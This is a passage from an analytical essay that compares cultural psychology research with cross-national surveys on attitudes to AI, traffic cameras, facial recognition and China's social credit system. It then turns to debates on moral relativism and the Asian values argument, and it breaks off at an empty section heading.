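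Even a perfectly measured country average is a poor guide to how collectivist any one person is. The difference in collectivism between China and North America is 0.66 standard deviations, close to what Oyserman and colleagues call large. If scores in both places follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen American about 68 times in 100. In a sample with equal numbers from each country, nationality would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores, and differences among people of the same nationality would account for the rest. On individualism, a randomly chosen American would score higher than a randomly chosen Japanese respondent about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two countries did not differ.

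Matsumoto and colleagues (1996) reported large differences among Japanese individuals and groups. *Development and validation of the Japanese version*, a 2024 study of another such questionnaire, sorted 476 Japanese respondents into 180 with high individualism, 203 with high collectivism, and 93 who were low on both. This kind of statistical sorting produces groups from almost any sample, so the study does not establish that 38 per cent of Japanese people are individualists, but it still shows that a single number for Japan leaves out much of the variation within the country.

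### Rice farmers and wheat farmers

Some researchers measure individualism indirectly instead of asking people to describe themselves. In *A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence*, Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009) used several such tasks to compare people in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. In one task, participants drew their social network with a circle for each person, and the researchers compared the size of the participants' own circles with those of their friends. Americans and Western Europeans drew themselves a good deal larger than their friends, while the Japanese did so less. Japan fits the collectivist stereotype on this measure, although it is doubtful how well the size of a circle reflects someone's values.

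Thomas Talhelm has used similar tasks to study differences within China. He theorises that rice-growing regions are more collectivist than wheat-growing ones because flooded paddies need so much labour and shared irrigation that farmers have to depend on one another. In 2014 he and his colleagues reported that students from the rice-growing south of China were more interdependent than students from the wheat-growing north. Hu and Yuan (2015), in a commentary on that study, *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture*, put the sample at 1,162 students and object to how the study grouped corn and soybeans when comparing wheat with rice. Northern and southern China also differ in climate, history and many other ways. *The Lineage Theory of the Regional Variation of Individualism/Collectivism in China* describes a rival theory, based on climate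 and wealth, that predicts the weakest collectivism in several of the southeastern provinces where the rice theory predicts the strongest.

Talhelm and Dong found a better test. In the 1950s the Chinese government founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. One was low enough beside the Yellow River to irrigate rice, but the other was too high for that, so it grew wheat. Officials sent veterans, young people and ordinary citizens to the farms without matching them to the crop. Of the 234 farmers Talhelm and Dong tested in 2017, only one came from a province that mainly grows rice. The two farms also belonged to the same state group and changed their economic policies at about the same time.

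Rice farmers exaggerated their own size less than wheat farmers did when they drew themselves with their families. The difference was about two-thirds as large as the one earlier research found between Britain and Japan. In a second task, farmers imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured the friend by about 24 dollars more than wheat farmers did, roughly half the difference between Singapore and the United States in an earlier study. In a third task, farmers chose which two things belong together. Rice farmers were more likely than wheat farmers to pair things by relationship, such as a rabbit and a carrot, instead of by category, such as a rabbit and a cat.

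If the rice theory is right, some of the differences people attribute to ancient Asian philosophy could develop within one lifetime between neighbouring farms. Talhelm and Dong's results only partly support this. Rice and wheat farmers did not differ significantly when they drew friends, and they differed on the rabbit task only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and mothers' education. The researchers also couldn't sample the farmers at random and had not registered their analysis in advance. The type of farm accounts for only about 2 or 3 per cent of the variation among the farmers on each task. Still, the study is closer to an experiment than most comparisons between countries, and it found differences between people who share a government, a province and mostly a heritage.

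### Several ways to be independent

Vignoles and colleagues doubted that independence is one thing at all. They gave 62 statements about the self to students in 16 countries, found seven patterns in the answers, and then tested the seven on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. People could be independent or interdependent in

- how they define themselves, by difference or similarity;
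- how far they feel other people's joys and losses as their own;
- whether they decide alone or let others influence them;
- whether they rely on themselves or on others;
- whether they behave consistently or adapt to their company;
- whether they say what they think or keep the peace;
- whether they put their own interests or their commitments to others first.

Vignoles and colleagues found that cultural groups that were independent in one of these seven ways did not tend to be independent in the others, which they should have been if Markus and Kitayama's contrast described whole cultures. Almost half of the correlations between the seven were negative across cultural groups, so a group high on one kind of independence was often low on another. Vignoles and colleagues conclude that the original account of North America and East Asia was partly accurate, but that a single contrast cannot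 describe the variation around the world. Latin Americans, for example, hold collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asians do, yet mostly describe themselves as at least as independent as Westerners.

The samples were not representative, because the researchers often recruited through their own contacts or asked students to question relatives. The seven dimensions still help to show which questions matter for privacy. Whether the woman who shares an AI assistant with her parents tells her father about the biopsy may depend on whether she makes decisions alone and whether she would hide her feelings to keep the peace, but hardly on whether she likes to stand out in a crowd. A general individualism score combines all of these, and the Japanese results showed that the part about standing out can determine which country scores higher.

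### Wealth and generation

Hofstede found that richer countries tended to be more individualist, and many people expect Asian societies to become individualist like America as they grow rich. Japan offers some support for this. *Are common names becoming less common?* reports that Japanese parents have become less likely to give a baby a name with a common pronunciation, which suggests that more of them want a distinctive child. However, the share of parents who write the name with common Chinese characters rose. In *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan*, Ogihara (2017) thinks individualism is rising there while collectivism persists, and that people find the mixture difficult. Japanese people who care most about personal achievement have fewer close friends and are less satisfied with their lives, a pattern that does not appear in the United States.

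Wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Taiwan was much richer than mainland China when psychologists did the studies in the meta-analysis, but it differed more from the United States than the mainland did. In most of the 60 countries studied, people with more education and income tend to focus more on themselves. In Japan and other countries with a Confucian heritage, they also tend to be more concerned with other people, while in the United States that link is weaker or even reversed. A richer China might therefore become more individualist without becoming less collectivist, which is possible if the two are separate.

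### Loyal to whom?

In the business task, rice and wheat farmers differed most in how they treated the stranger. Rice farmers punished a dishonest stranger more harshly. Talhelm and Dong take this as evidence against the common picture of collectivists as kind to everyone. They argue that collectivism is about duties within close and trusted relationships, and that it can leave people outside those relationships with less.

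The World Values Survey has a similar difficulty measuring trust. Its respondents in China are unusually likely to agree that "most people can be trusted". Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) compared this answer with answers to separate questions about trust in family, neighbours and people met for the first time. They found that respondents in countries with a Confucian heritage tended to take "most people" to mean a narrower circle. Someone can trust most of the people she deals with and still be reluctant to let a stranger or an unfamiliar company hold her medical records.

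Collectivism also differs from deference to the state. Only 17 per cent of the collectivism scales that Oyserman and colleagues examined include questions about hierarchy, and their example concerns respect for authority figures whom the respondent deals with in person. Hofstede measured acceptance of unequal power separately, and France scored higher on it than Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, although he also found France strongly individualist. So a high score for collectivism gives a government little reason to expect that its citizens will accept facial recognition at crossings. It could instead ask them whether the government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, a question used in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey.

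## What do people in different countries want from AI, and what do they accept?

People can tell a survey that privacy matters without giving anything up for it, so their answers reveal little about what they would give up. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems. Each person imagined AI helping with a medical diagnosis, a bank loan or a university course, then made eleven choices, each between two systems. Every system had four principles, picked at random from the eleven that Jobin and colleagues had found in AI ethics documents, with a few words on what each would mean for users.

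Researchers can use choices like these to estimate how much each principle adds to a system's appeal. The estimate is a coefficient, β. If two systems are otherwise equal, people would choose the one with the principle with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−β), which is 50 per cent when β is zero. Privacy had the largest coefficient across the four countries, at 0.226, so people would pick the system offering it about 56 per cent of the time. Justice and fairness came second and transparency third. Beneficence came eighth of the eleven, and sustainability and solidarity came last.

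The table converts some of the national coefficients into percentages. It omits the Americans, who valued trust more than average and were close to the average on everything else.

| Principle offered | China | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| Justice and fairness | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| Transparency | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Non-maleficence | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| Beneficence | 50% | 51% | 54% |
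| Solidarity | 50% | 50% | 49% |

Privacy affected people's choices much less in China than in Australia, with coefficients of 0.076 and 0.372. This is consistent with Chinese people putting the community first. But if they did, beneficence and solidarity would be expected to matter more in China too. Both had almost no effect on Chinese choices, and beneficence mattered most in Australia.

The wording makes this a weaker test of community values than it first appears. Beneficence meant that developers had designed the system to "do good" for its users, which a person could want for selfish reasons. Solidarity was closer to a community value because its description included social cohesion, workers' rights and a social safety net. The translations also differ a little. The German heading for beneficence, *Gemeinwohl*, means the common good, while the Chinese one, *rén'ài*, is an old word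 for benevolence. Non-maleficence was translated into Chinese as *wú èyì*, "without malice", which may have made the principle less attractive because people don't usually think of software as malicious.

### Different preferences, or noisier choices?

Small coefficients can mean that people don't care about a principle or that they chose less consistently. Someone who picks half her answers at random will appear to care less about everything. Carroll and colleagues' statistical test showed differences between the countries, but they acknowledge that it cannot separate differences in preferences from differences in consistency.

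If Chinese respondents had roughly the same priorities as Germans but chose more erratically, all their coefficients would be smaller by about the same factor. The Chinese coefficients add up to a little under half of the German ones. Shrinking the German privacy coefficient in the same proportion gives about 0.10. The Chinese figure is 0.076, and the difference is well within the margin of error, so the results are compatible with this explanation. They are also compatible with Chinese respondents caring somewhat less about privacy in particular, since justice and transparency ranked ahead of it in China and behind it in Germany.

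The researchers also sorted respondents into four groups by their patterns of choice. The largest group made up 47 per cent of the sample and had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, defined as developers accepting legal liability. Chinese respondents were about 16 percentage points more likely than average to belong to this group. Carroll and colleagues call it "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to look after ethics for them. However, respondents who answered carelessly just to collect their payment would produce much the same pattern.

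The Chinese participants came from the online panel Credamo, and everyone else came from Prolific. Panels can differ in how carefully their members answer, and these differences can't be separated from differences between countries in this design. Age is a smaller concern. The Chinese respondents were 32.5 years old on average and the Americans 42, but the Germans were only a year older than the Chinese, and age did not predict which group a person fell into.

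The situation people imagined mattered about as much as where they lived. Being in the medical group raised the coefficient for non-maleficence by 0.150, and the coefficient for privacy was lower in China by nearly the same amount. Anyone predicting what a person in China expects from AI should probably consider what the AI is for before looking at the national average.

### Control over AI, or a connection with it

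In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) started from the contrast between independent and interdependent selves, which co-author Hazel Markus had helped to introduce. They reasoned that people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings would want to control AI, while people who see themselves as part of their surroundings would want to feel connected to it. They asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine a future AI system, such as one that managed a home or monitored endangered species.

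On a five-point scale, Chinese respondents rated control over AI as less important than European Americans did (3.72 vs. 4.21) and connection with AI as more important (3.81 vs. 2.61). The effect sizes are about 0.5 for control and 1.2 for connection. The gap in connection is larger than almost any difference in individualism or collectivism that psychologists have found between China and the United States. About 82 per cent of Chinese respondents preferred an AI with feelings to one without, compared with 24 per cent of European Americans. African Americans were between the two groups on feelings and connection, and close to European Americans on control.

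The Chinese group was younger, richer and 70 per cent male, although the differences in answers remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Only 66 per cent of Chinese respondents passed the attention checks, against 89 per cent of European Americans. The researchers measured how people saw themselves in a pilot study with different participants, so they could not check whether the people who felt most interdependent also wanted connection. The average results fit the theory, but they would also fit any other theory that predicts Chinese people are more relaxed about AI.

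People who want a warm relationship with a home assistant are not necessarily willing to let the government use it. Chinese respondents still rated the importance of control well above the midpoint of the scale. A woman who wants an assistant with feelings might be especially upset if it told her father about her biopsy.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

In the largest experiment on public attitudes to AI, players of an online game decided which of two groups a self-driving car would kill when its brakes failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players everywhere tended to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Overall, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely than old ones to survive.

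The researchers then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their average choices were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America, France and some places France once governed. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which may reflect respect for the old. But the clusters don't match cultural regions neatly, since the Eastern one includes both Confucian and Muslim societies, and France was closer to Latin America than to Germany.

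Two of the results are relevant to the cameras at the crossing. Players in countries that score high on individualism were more inclined to save the larger group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if collectivism simply meant being readier to sacrifice a few people for the many. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, so attitudes to jaywalkers may depend partly on whether people are used to rules that work.

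The players were volunteers, and a large share were young men. They also could not decline to choose. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat everyone equally, most did so for features such as sex and social status. The clusters probably reflect some differences in moral emphasis, but they are a poor guide to what people would want manufacturers to build.

### Who should make the rules

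For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

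Across all seven countries pooled together, aiming for safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance. Without the weights that correct for who answered the survey, the preference was statistically significant in both India and China, so it is better to call it weak there than absent.

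Chinese respondents nevertheless agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation in general, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, against 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. They also rated every kind of proposal higher, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people habitually use rating scales. Forced choices avoid that problem. Careless answering is a less likely explanation here than in the experiment on ethical principles, because 69 per cent of Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, compared with 57 per cent of Americans and 47 per cent of Indians.

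Views on who should have authority over AI do not divide between Asia and the West. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States all preferred governments to technology firms, the Chinese most strongly. Indians had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Indians, Germans and Britons wanted international rules, the Chinese wanted national ones, and Americans had no preference. Perhaps people in China and the United States see less need for other countries' help because their own countries lead in AI.

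Views also differed by class. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs were 8.5 percentage points less likely to favour safety over innovation than those with none of these. In both Beijing and Brussels, most people who write AI principles belong to the first group.

### Traffic cameras with and without AI

The experiments so far asked what people would want from AI in general, but in *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked about a case very close to the nurse and the stallholder's dispute. They described three traffic camera systems to people in China, Europe and the United States and analysed 601 valid responses, about 200 from each region. In the first system, officers watch the footage. In the second, AI watches it and identifies drivers and pedestrians who break the rules. The third also recognises offenders' faces and displays their photographs,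 names and identity numbers on roadside screens, as the police did in Jinan. The table gives average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in China, Europe and the United States accept ordinary cameras equally. Adding AI lowers acceptance by about a point in Europe and the United States but makes no difference in China. Acceptance of AI cameras is therefore 1.04 standard deviations higher in China than in Europe, and 1.30 higher than in the United States. For the screens, the gaps are 1.76 and 1.58, which are very large for this kind of research.

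The screens had the lowest average rating everywhere, but only by a small margin in China. Chinese respondents rated them reliably lower than AI cameras without screens, by 0.28 standard deviations, but not reliably lower than ordinary cameras. European respondents rated them almost a full standard deviation lower than AI cameras without screens.

Chinese and Western respondents seem to disagree more about whether AI makes cameras worse than about how to weigh a loss of privacy against safety. Chinese respondents rated AI cameras as no more capable than ordinary ones, hardly any riskier and just as transparent, while Europeans and Americans thought AI made the system less capable, riskier and more opaque. So Chinese respondents don't seem to be accepting a loss of privacy because they expect AI to prevent more accidents.

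Wang and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through online platforms and personal contacts. The questionnaire was available only in English and Chinese, so respondents in Poland or Spain had to read a foreign language, and Europeans who do that easily are not typical. The researchers suggest that collectivism or long exposure to AI may explain the Chinese respondents' answers, but they measured neither. They also added face recognition, names and screens all at once, so we can't tell which of these features people disliked.

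### Faces and phones

*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked more than 6,000 internet users in four countries whether they accepted facial recognition. About 67 per cent did in China, 50 per cent in Britain, 48 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. The Western countries also differed from one another, with Britain about 12 points above Germany and 17 below China. In every country, people who found the technology convenient and reliable were more likely to accept it.

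In the same year, a research centre attached to a Guangzhou newspaper surveyed 6,152 people in China, and 74 per cent wanted the option of proving their identity without facial recognition. People can accept the technology in general and still object when a landlord makes it the only way into their building.

Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla found a similar ranking in *In times of crisis* (2022), which compares attitudes to contact-tracing apps in China, Germany and the United States during the first summer of the pandemic. Chinese respondents were again the most accepting, but the three countries had different systems. China's health codes assigned people a colour that decided whether they could enter a station or a shop, and refusing to use them meant staying at home. Germany had just introduced a voluntary app that kept records of contacts on the user's own phone, and the United States had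 no national app. People who need an app to buy groceries may come to accept it for that reason alone. China also had far fewer infections by then, which gave its citizens more reason to think the system worked.

### What the social credit system is

China's social credit system is a loose collection of records, blacklists and local experiments, most of which need little AI. It grew out of a plan that the State Council published in 2014. There is no national score for each citizen, although many people outside China believe that the government uses AI to calculate one from everything a person does.

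Much of China's social credit system concerns companies. Regulators record whether firms pay their taxes, sell safe food and obey the law, and share these records across departments. *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control*, an article for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, draws on Kostka's research. It notes that a downgrade could ruin a firm, and that many citizens expect the system to make businesses more honest. For individuals, the best-known part is a court blacklist of people who can pay a legal judgment but refuse to. Anyone on it may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.

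Some local governments in China experimented with scoring residents. The city of Rongcheng gave each adult resident 1,000 points, then added points for good conduct and subtracted them for bad conduct. In 2020 the central government told officials that they needed a legal basis for recording and punishing behaviour in this way. Private companies ran their own schemes. Sesame Credit, from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, scored users who signed up and let those with high scores rent things without a deposit.

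These schemes have different purposes, and a person might support one and reject another. According to *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a summary of Kostka's research published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, earlier researchers had analysed social credit both as a way to regulate markets and as part of the Communist Party's strategy of social control. A survey respondent who approves of "social credit" may be thinking of a restaurant's hygiene record, a court's list of debtors or a free umbrella.

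### How popular is it?

Kostka (2019) surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in early 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, and about 1 per cent disapproved. Most respondents had used a commercial scheme, but few knew they belonged to a government one, so many were probably judging commercial schemes such as Sesame Credit. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) describes this as the first survey on the topic and says that Western writers had often assumed Chinese people care less about privacy.

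People who were wealthier, better educated, urban or older approved most. Good Authority, a political science site, reports two explanations from interviews: these groups gain the most from perks such as deposit-free car rental and quick hotel check-in, and they tend to see the systems more as a way to make other people more honest than as state surveillance.

Support also depends on what officials monitor. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, reports that 75 per cent of respondents supported recording misbehaviour on trains and 74 per cent supported recording people who spread rumours online. Passengers can easily see the benefit of recording misbehaviour such as smoking, but officials have more room to decide what counts as a rumour.

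Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung reports that three-quarters of Kostka's respondents thought Chinese society had a problem with trust and that social credit could help. They were hardly worried that the government might misuse their data for surveillance, but most also believed that the intelligence services could get it anyway. Some of this apparent approval may therefore be resignation, since people who are sure the state already has their records lose little by letting a scheme use them to offer a discount.

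### Five explanations of Chinese acceptance

Chinese respondents accept AI cameras, facial recognition and social credit more readily than most Western readers expect. Their culture may put the community's safety above personal privacy. Or they may trust their government, have benefited from the technology, not know how the state can misuse it, or be careful about what they tell researchers. Several of these explanations are probably true, but they lead to very different conclusions about what Chinese people value. If respondents are mainly being careful, we can learn little about their values from the surveys.

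*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) provides the best evidence on how information affects support for social credit. In an experiment with 750 students in three regions of China, some received information about how the state could use social credit for repression, and others about how it helps to maintain social order. Information about repression reduced support significantly, by 12 per cent according to SCCEI's summary of the research, *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, while information about social order did not increase it.

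Because the researchers assigned the information at random, the groups should have had the same culture, trust in government and experience of perks, so none of these can explain why one group became less supportive. Learning a fact changed what the students supported without changing their values, so their earlier support cannot have come from those values alone.

The students may have had little to learn about social order because they had already heard about it. Xu and colleagues also examined 650 reports on social credit in state media and found that only about 18 (2.8 per cent) portrayed it negatively at all. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. That survey alone is weak evidence that state media increased support, since loyal citizens may prefer state media to begin with. Xu and colleagues also point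 out that it is easy to keep people ignorant of digital repression because it is targeted and mostly invisible. Someone who has never organised a protest may never meet anyone whom the system has kept off a train for political reasons.

Limited information does not explain most of the support, because a popular system would still be popular after a 12 per cent fall. The experiment also took place only in China. Americans might lose as much enthusiasm for number-plate cameras if they read about the searches in Dayton. Information would then affect support in both countries without explaining why it is higher in China.

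Guarded answers are harder to rule out. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a view without asking anyone to reveal theirs. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Others see the same list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement. The share of Chinese respondents who said they supported the regime when asked directly was about 25 percentage points higher than the list estimate.

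Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to social credit. If it did, approval would fall from about 80 per cent to about 55, still a majority. But Robinson and Tannenberg found that wealthy and urban people hid their views the most, and these groups were among those who told Kostka that they approved of social credit most. Their higher approval could reflect the benefits they have experienced or caution about criticising the system, since they have more perks to enjoy and also more to lose by complaining.

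The traffic study helps a little here. AI lowered acceptance of the cameras by a point in Europe but not in China. If Chinese respondents had added a point to everything that involved the police, their ratings of all three camera systems would have risen equally, which could not explain this difference. Caution could explain it only if people hide a larger share of their objections when they have more of them, which is possible. Respondents who read the three descriptions quickly would also rate them similarly, though the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under two and a half minutes.

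The experiment with the students is also some evidence against caution as an explanation. After reading about repression, the students said they supported the system less. If they had been frightened, they should have become more careful and said they supported it more. At least some Chinese students will tell a researcher they have doubts about a government programme once they have a reason to.

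The evidence on trust in government is mostly correlational. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with more confidence in their government were more willing to let it write the rules for AI. But people who exaggerate their confidence in a government will probably also exaggerate their support for its cameras, which would produce the same correlation. No study described here asked people whether they would accept the same system if the police, a local council or a company ran it, which would be a better test.

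### What is left for culture?

Culture is usually the first explanation people offer, and it has been tested least rigorously. No study described here showed that more collectivist individuals accept more surveillance. The Chinese participants in the choice experiment did not favour solidarity, and the respondents in the traffic study did not accept ordinary cameras more than Europeans did. A general readiness to give up privacy for the community should have raised acceptance of ordinary cameras as well, although these may reduce privacy too little for opinions to differ.

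A narrower cultural explanation, distrust of other people, fits the evidence better. Many of Kostka's respondents supported social credit because they did not trust others to behave. In *Protecting society from itself*, Steinhardt and Göbel (2026) analysed more than 1,500 social media posts about the system and concluded that the state had some success in presenting it as protection against a society without norms. This explanation is almost the opposite of the familiar view that Asians accept surveillance because they feel at one with their community. It is consistent with the idea that collectivists are loyal to a small circle and wary of everyone outside it, since cameras and blacklists are presented mainly as ways to control strangers. But a government would also want people to believe they need protection from each other, so culture and limited information are still difficult to separate.

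Most of these studies cannot separate the effect of culture from that of political system, because China is the only Asian country in the choice experiment, the traffic study and Kostka's comparisons. The survey on regulation also includes India. People there resembled the Chinese in caring less about safety relative to innovation, but they had no particular wish for the government to be in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in both countries may simply want the growth they expect technology to bring.

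## Can social benefit and privacy be specified for everyone?

Even if a better survey proved that culture explains why Chinese respondents accept AI cameras that Germans reject, anyone writing one rule for both countries would still have to decide whether one side is mistaken. A universalist thinks there is a single true or most justified morality, so two societies that disagree about the same camera under the same conditions cannot both be right. A relativist denies this. Other writers leave that dispute open and look for norms that people could accept for different reasons.

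### From disagreement to relativism

The popular argument for relativism has two premises:

1. Societies disagree deeply about how much privacy matters.
2. If societies disagree deeply about a moral question, it has no single correct answer.

Even if Asian and Western societies disagree about how much privacy matters, the question may still have a single correct answer. The disagreement itself is less certain than people usually assume, because the measured differences between Asia and the West are inconsistent. But philosophers, including relativists, mainly reject the inference from disagreement to there being no correct answer. David Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, defends a form of relativism but accepts that people can disagree about a question that has one right answer. They may lack the evidence to settle it, interpret the evidence through different frameworks, or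 have a motive for believing one side. Wong's example is the successful person who thinks he did it all himself because he remembers the obstacles better than the help. An official who has just bought cameras for every crossing has a similar motive for believing that they save lives.

A relativist can repair the argument by replacing the second premise. The new premise is that some disagreements would persist even if both sides knew the facts and reasoned well, and that the best explanation for these is that more than one answer is justified. The argument then depends on which disagreements would persist. Chinese students supported social credit less after researchers told them how the state could use it for repression, so some of the original disagreement with Western critics was probably about facts, but nobody knows how much would remain if everyone were fully informed.

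Even a moral disagreement that reasoning could not resolve would not prove relativism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one could conclude instead that nobody knows the answer, or that moral judgements cannot be true or false.

Relativists also have to specify the group whose morality counts. The stallholder in Hanoi belongs to a country, a city and a trade, and perhaps to a religion. If morality is whatever her government endorses, she is wrong by definition to object to the cameras, but if the morality of street vendors counts, the police may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing the group is itself a moral decision, and that nobody has an objective way to identify the groups to which moral truth is relative. A relativist could avoid the choice by making morality relative to each person, but would then lose the shared standards that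 made relativism more attractive than the view that anything goes.

Relativism also makes it unclear what the two sides disagree about. If "secret cameras are wrong" means "wrong by our standards", a German can assert it and a Chinese official can deny it without contradicting each other, much as two people in different cities can report different weather. Their conflict is then practical, since they may still need to agree on what a camera sold in both countries will do, and relativism doesn't provide a way to reach that agreement.

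### More than one morality, but not every one

David Wong's view avoids some of these problems because he does not think that whatever a society accepts is right. He grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, where his mother told him she did not understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought the most important thing was to fulfil one's responsibilities, above all to family. Wong partly agreed with her and partly wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He finds the same conflict in *A Great Wall*, a 1986 film in which a girl in China learns about privacy from her American cousin and then objects to her mother opening her letters. The mother is baffled because she does not see why she should need permission to know what is happening in her daughter's life.

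Neither the mother nor the daughter has to deny that the other cares about something valuable. They rank relationship and autonomy differently. Wong's argument that both rankings can be justified goes roughly as follows:

1. Moralities develop in human cultures to promote and regulate cooperation, and to help each person keep their own motives in some order.
2. A morality that does these jobs badly is inadequate.
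3. Moralities that put relationship first and moralities that put autonomy first can both do them well.
4. Nothing else makes one of the adequate moralities the correct one.

He concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified moralities. For the family with the shared AI assistant, this could mean that a household that lets relatives read one another's medical records and a household that doesn't are both living by an adequate morality.

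The fourth premise is the most controversial. A Kantian would say that people are ends in themselves whether or not believing so helps them cooperate. The second premise also needs a standard for doing the jobs well. A society might cooperate smoothly because its women have learned to obey their guardians, and text messages telling guardians when the women travel would make cooperation even smoother. In an earlier book, *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong adds that the justification for a morality must not depend on falsehoods, which might exclude such a society. If women accept the messages only because everyone has told them they are less capable than men, the justification fails. A critic can ask whether this condition comes from the function of morality or from a prior belief that women deserve honest reasons. If it comes from the prior belief, Wong has put a universal moral principle into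 his account of the limits.

The view is still much more demanding than ordinary relativism. A government that uses it to defend its cameras has to show that the system helps people live together, and that people would still support the system if they knew the truth. Wong also argues that relationship and autonomy support each other as well as conflict. White Americans who had no relationship of care or respect with minorities were willing to deny them the vote, so someone who puts relationships first can have reasons to defend individual rights.

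Wong also asks more of universalists. Most people who are certain that a daughter's letters are her own have never seriously studied a tradition that disagrees, so they cannot tell whether its followers are less informed than they are. People were once just as certain of Euclid's axioms, which mathematicians now treat as one option among several. The comparison is limited, because physicists could test which geometry describes space, and it is hard to say what would count as a similar test of whether the letters are hers alone. But Wong presents the argument as a reason to keep inquiring, and he accepts that inquiry could favour the universalist.

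### The Asian values debate

In the early 1990s, several Asian politicians made a bolder claim than Wong's, saying that Asian societies put the community first and that Western governments had no right to tell them to do otherwise.

Singapore's parliament adopted five Shared Values in January 1991:

- nation before community and society above self;
- the family as the basic unit of society;
- community support and respect for the individual;
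- consensus, not conflict;
- racial and religious harmony.

Singapore's government feared that Western influence was making Singaporeans more individualist. The first version of its list of values, in 1989, did not include the one about the individual. In the white paper that introduced the list, the government wrote that rule by honourable people whom the public trusts suited Singapore better than the Western idea of limiting a government's powers as far as possible. This is a Confucian ideal, and the government had to assure the citizens who were not ethnically Chinese, about a quarter of the total, that it was not imposing Chinese values on them.

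In spring 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights. People often cite their Bangkok Declaration as the official statement of Asian values, but the governments did not use that phrase or claim that Asians care less about the individual. They accepted that human rights are "universal in nature" and asked others to bear in mind national and regional particularities and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They were firmer about sovereignty, non-interference and not making aid depend on human rights. They argued mostly about authority, so a government could sign the Declaration, agree with Germany about what privacy means and how much it matters, and still object to Germany judging its use of cameras.

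The same governments joined the consensus at the UN conference in Vienna that June. The final declaration mentions national and regional particularities, but states that every country has a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic and cultural system.

Lee Kuan Yew, who had been Singapore's prime minister until 1990, gave the best-known defence of putting the community first in a 1994 interview with the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. His case can be reconstructed like this:

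1. People can enjoy their freedoms only in an orderly society.
2. A society stays orderly only if people put family and society before themselves.
3. East Asian societies have largely kept this priority, while the United States has weakened it, with guns, drugs and violent crime as the result.
4. So East Asian governments may restrict individuals in ways that Americans would not accept.

Lee's main example concerned privacy. He said that a police or customs officer in Singapore who suspects someone of taking drugs can make them give a urine sample, and anyone who tests positive goes for treatment. An American officer who did this would be sued for violating the person's rights.

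Lee's first premise is universal, though he is often described as a relativist, and a European liberal could accept it. He justified order partly because it allows each person the "maximum enjoyment" of freedom. If his first two premises are true, they are also true in Chicago, and Americans should consider urine tests too. The argument then depends largely on empirical questions, such as whether the tests reduce addiction and whether a less intrusive policy would work as well. American crime rates do not settle these questions, since Japan, without Singapore's laws, had far less crime than the United States, and Western European countries with strong individual rights had fewer murders.

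### Who speaks for a culture?

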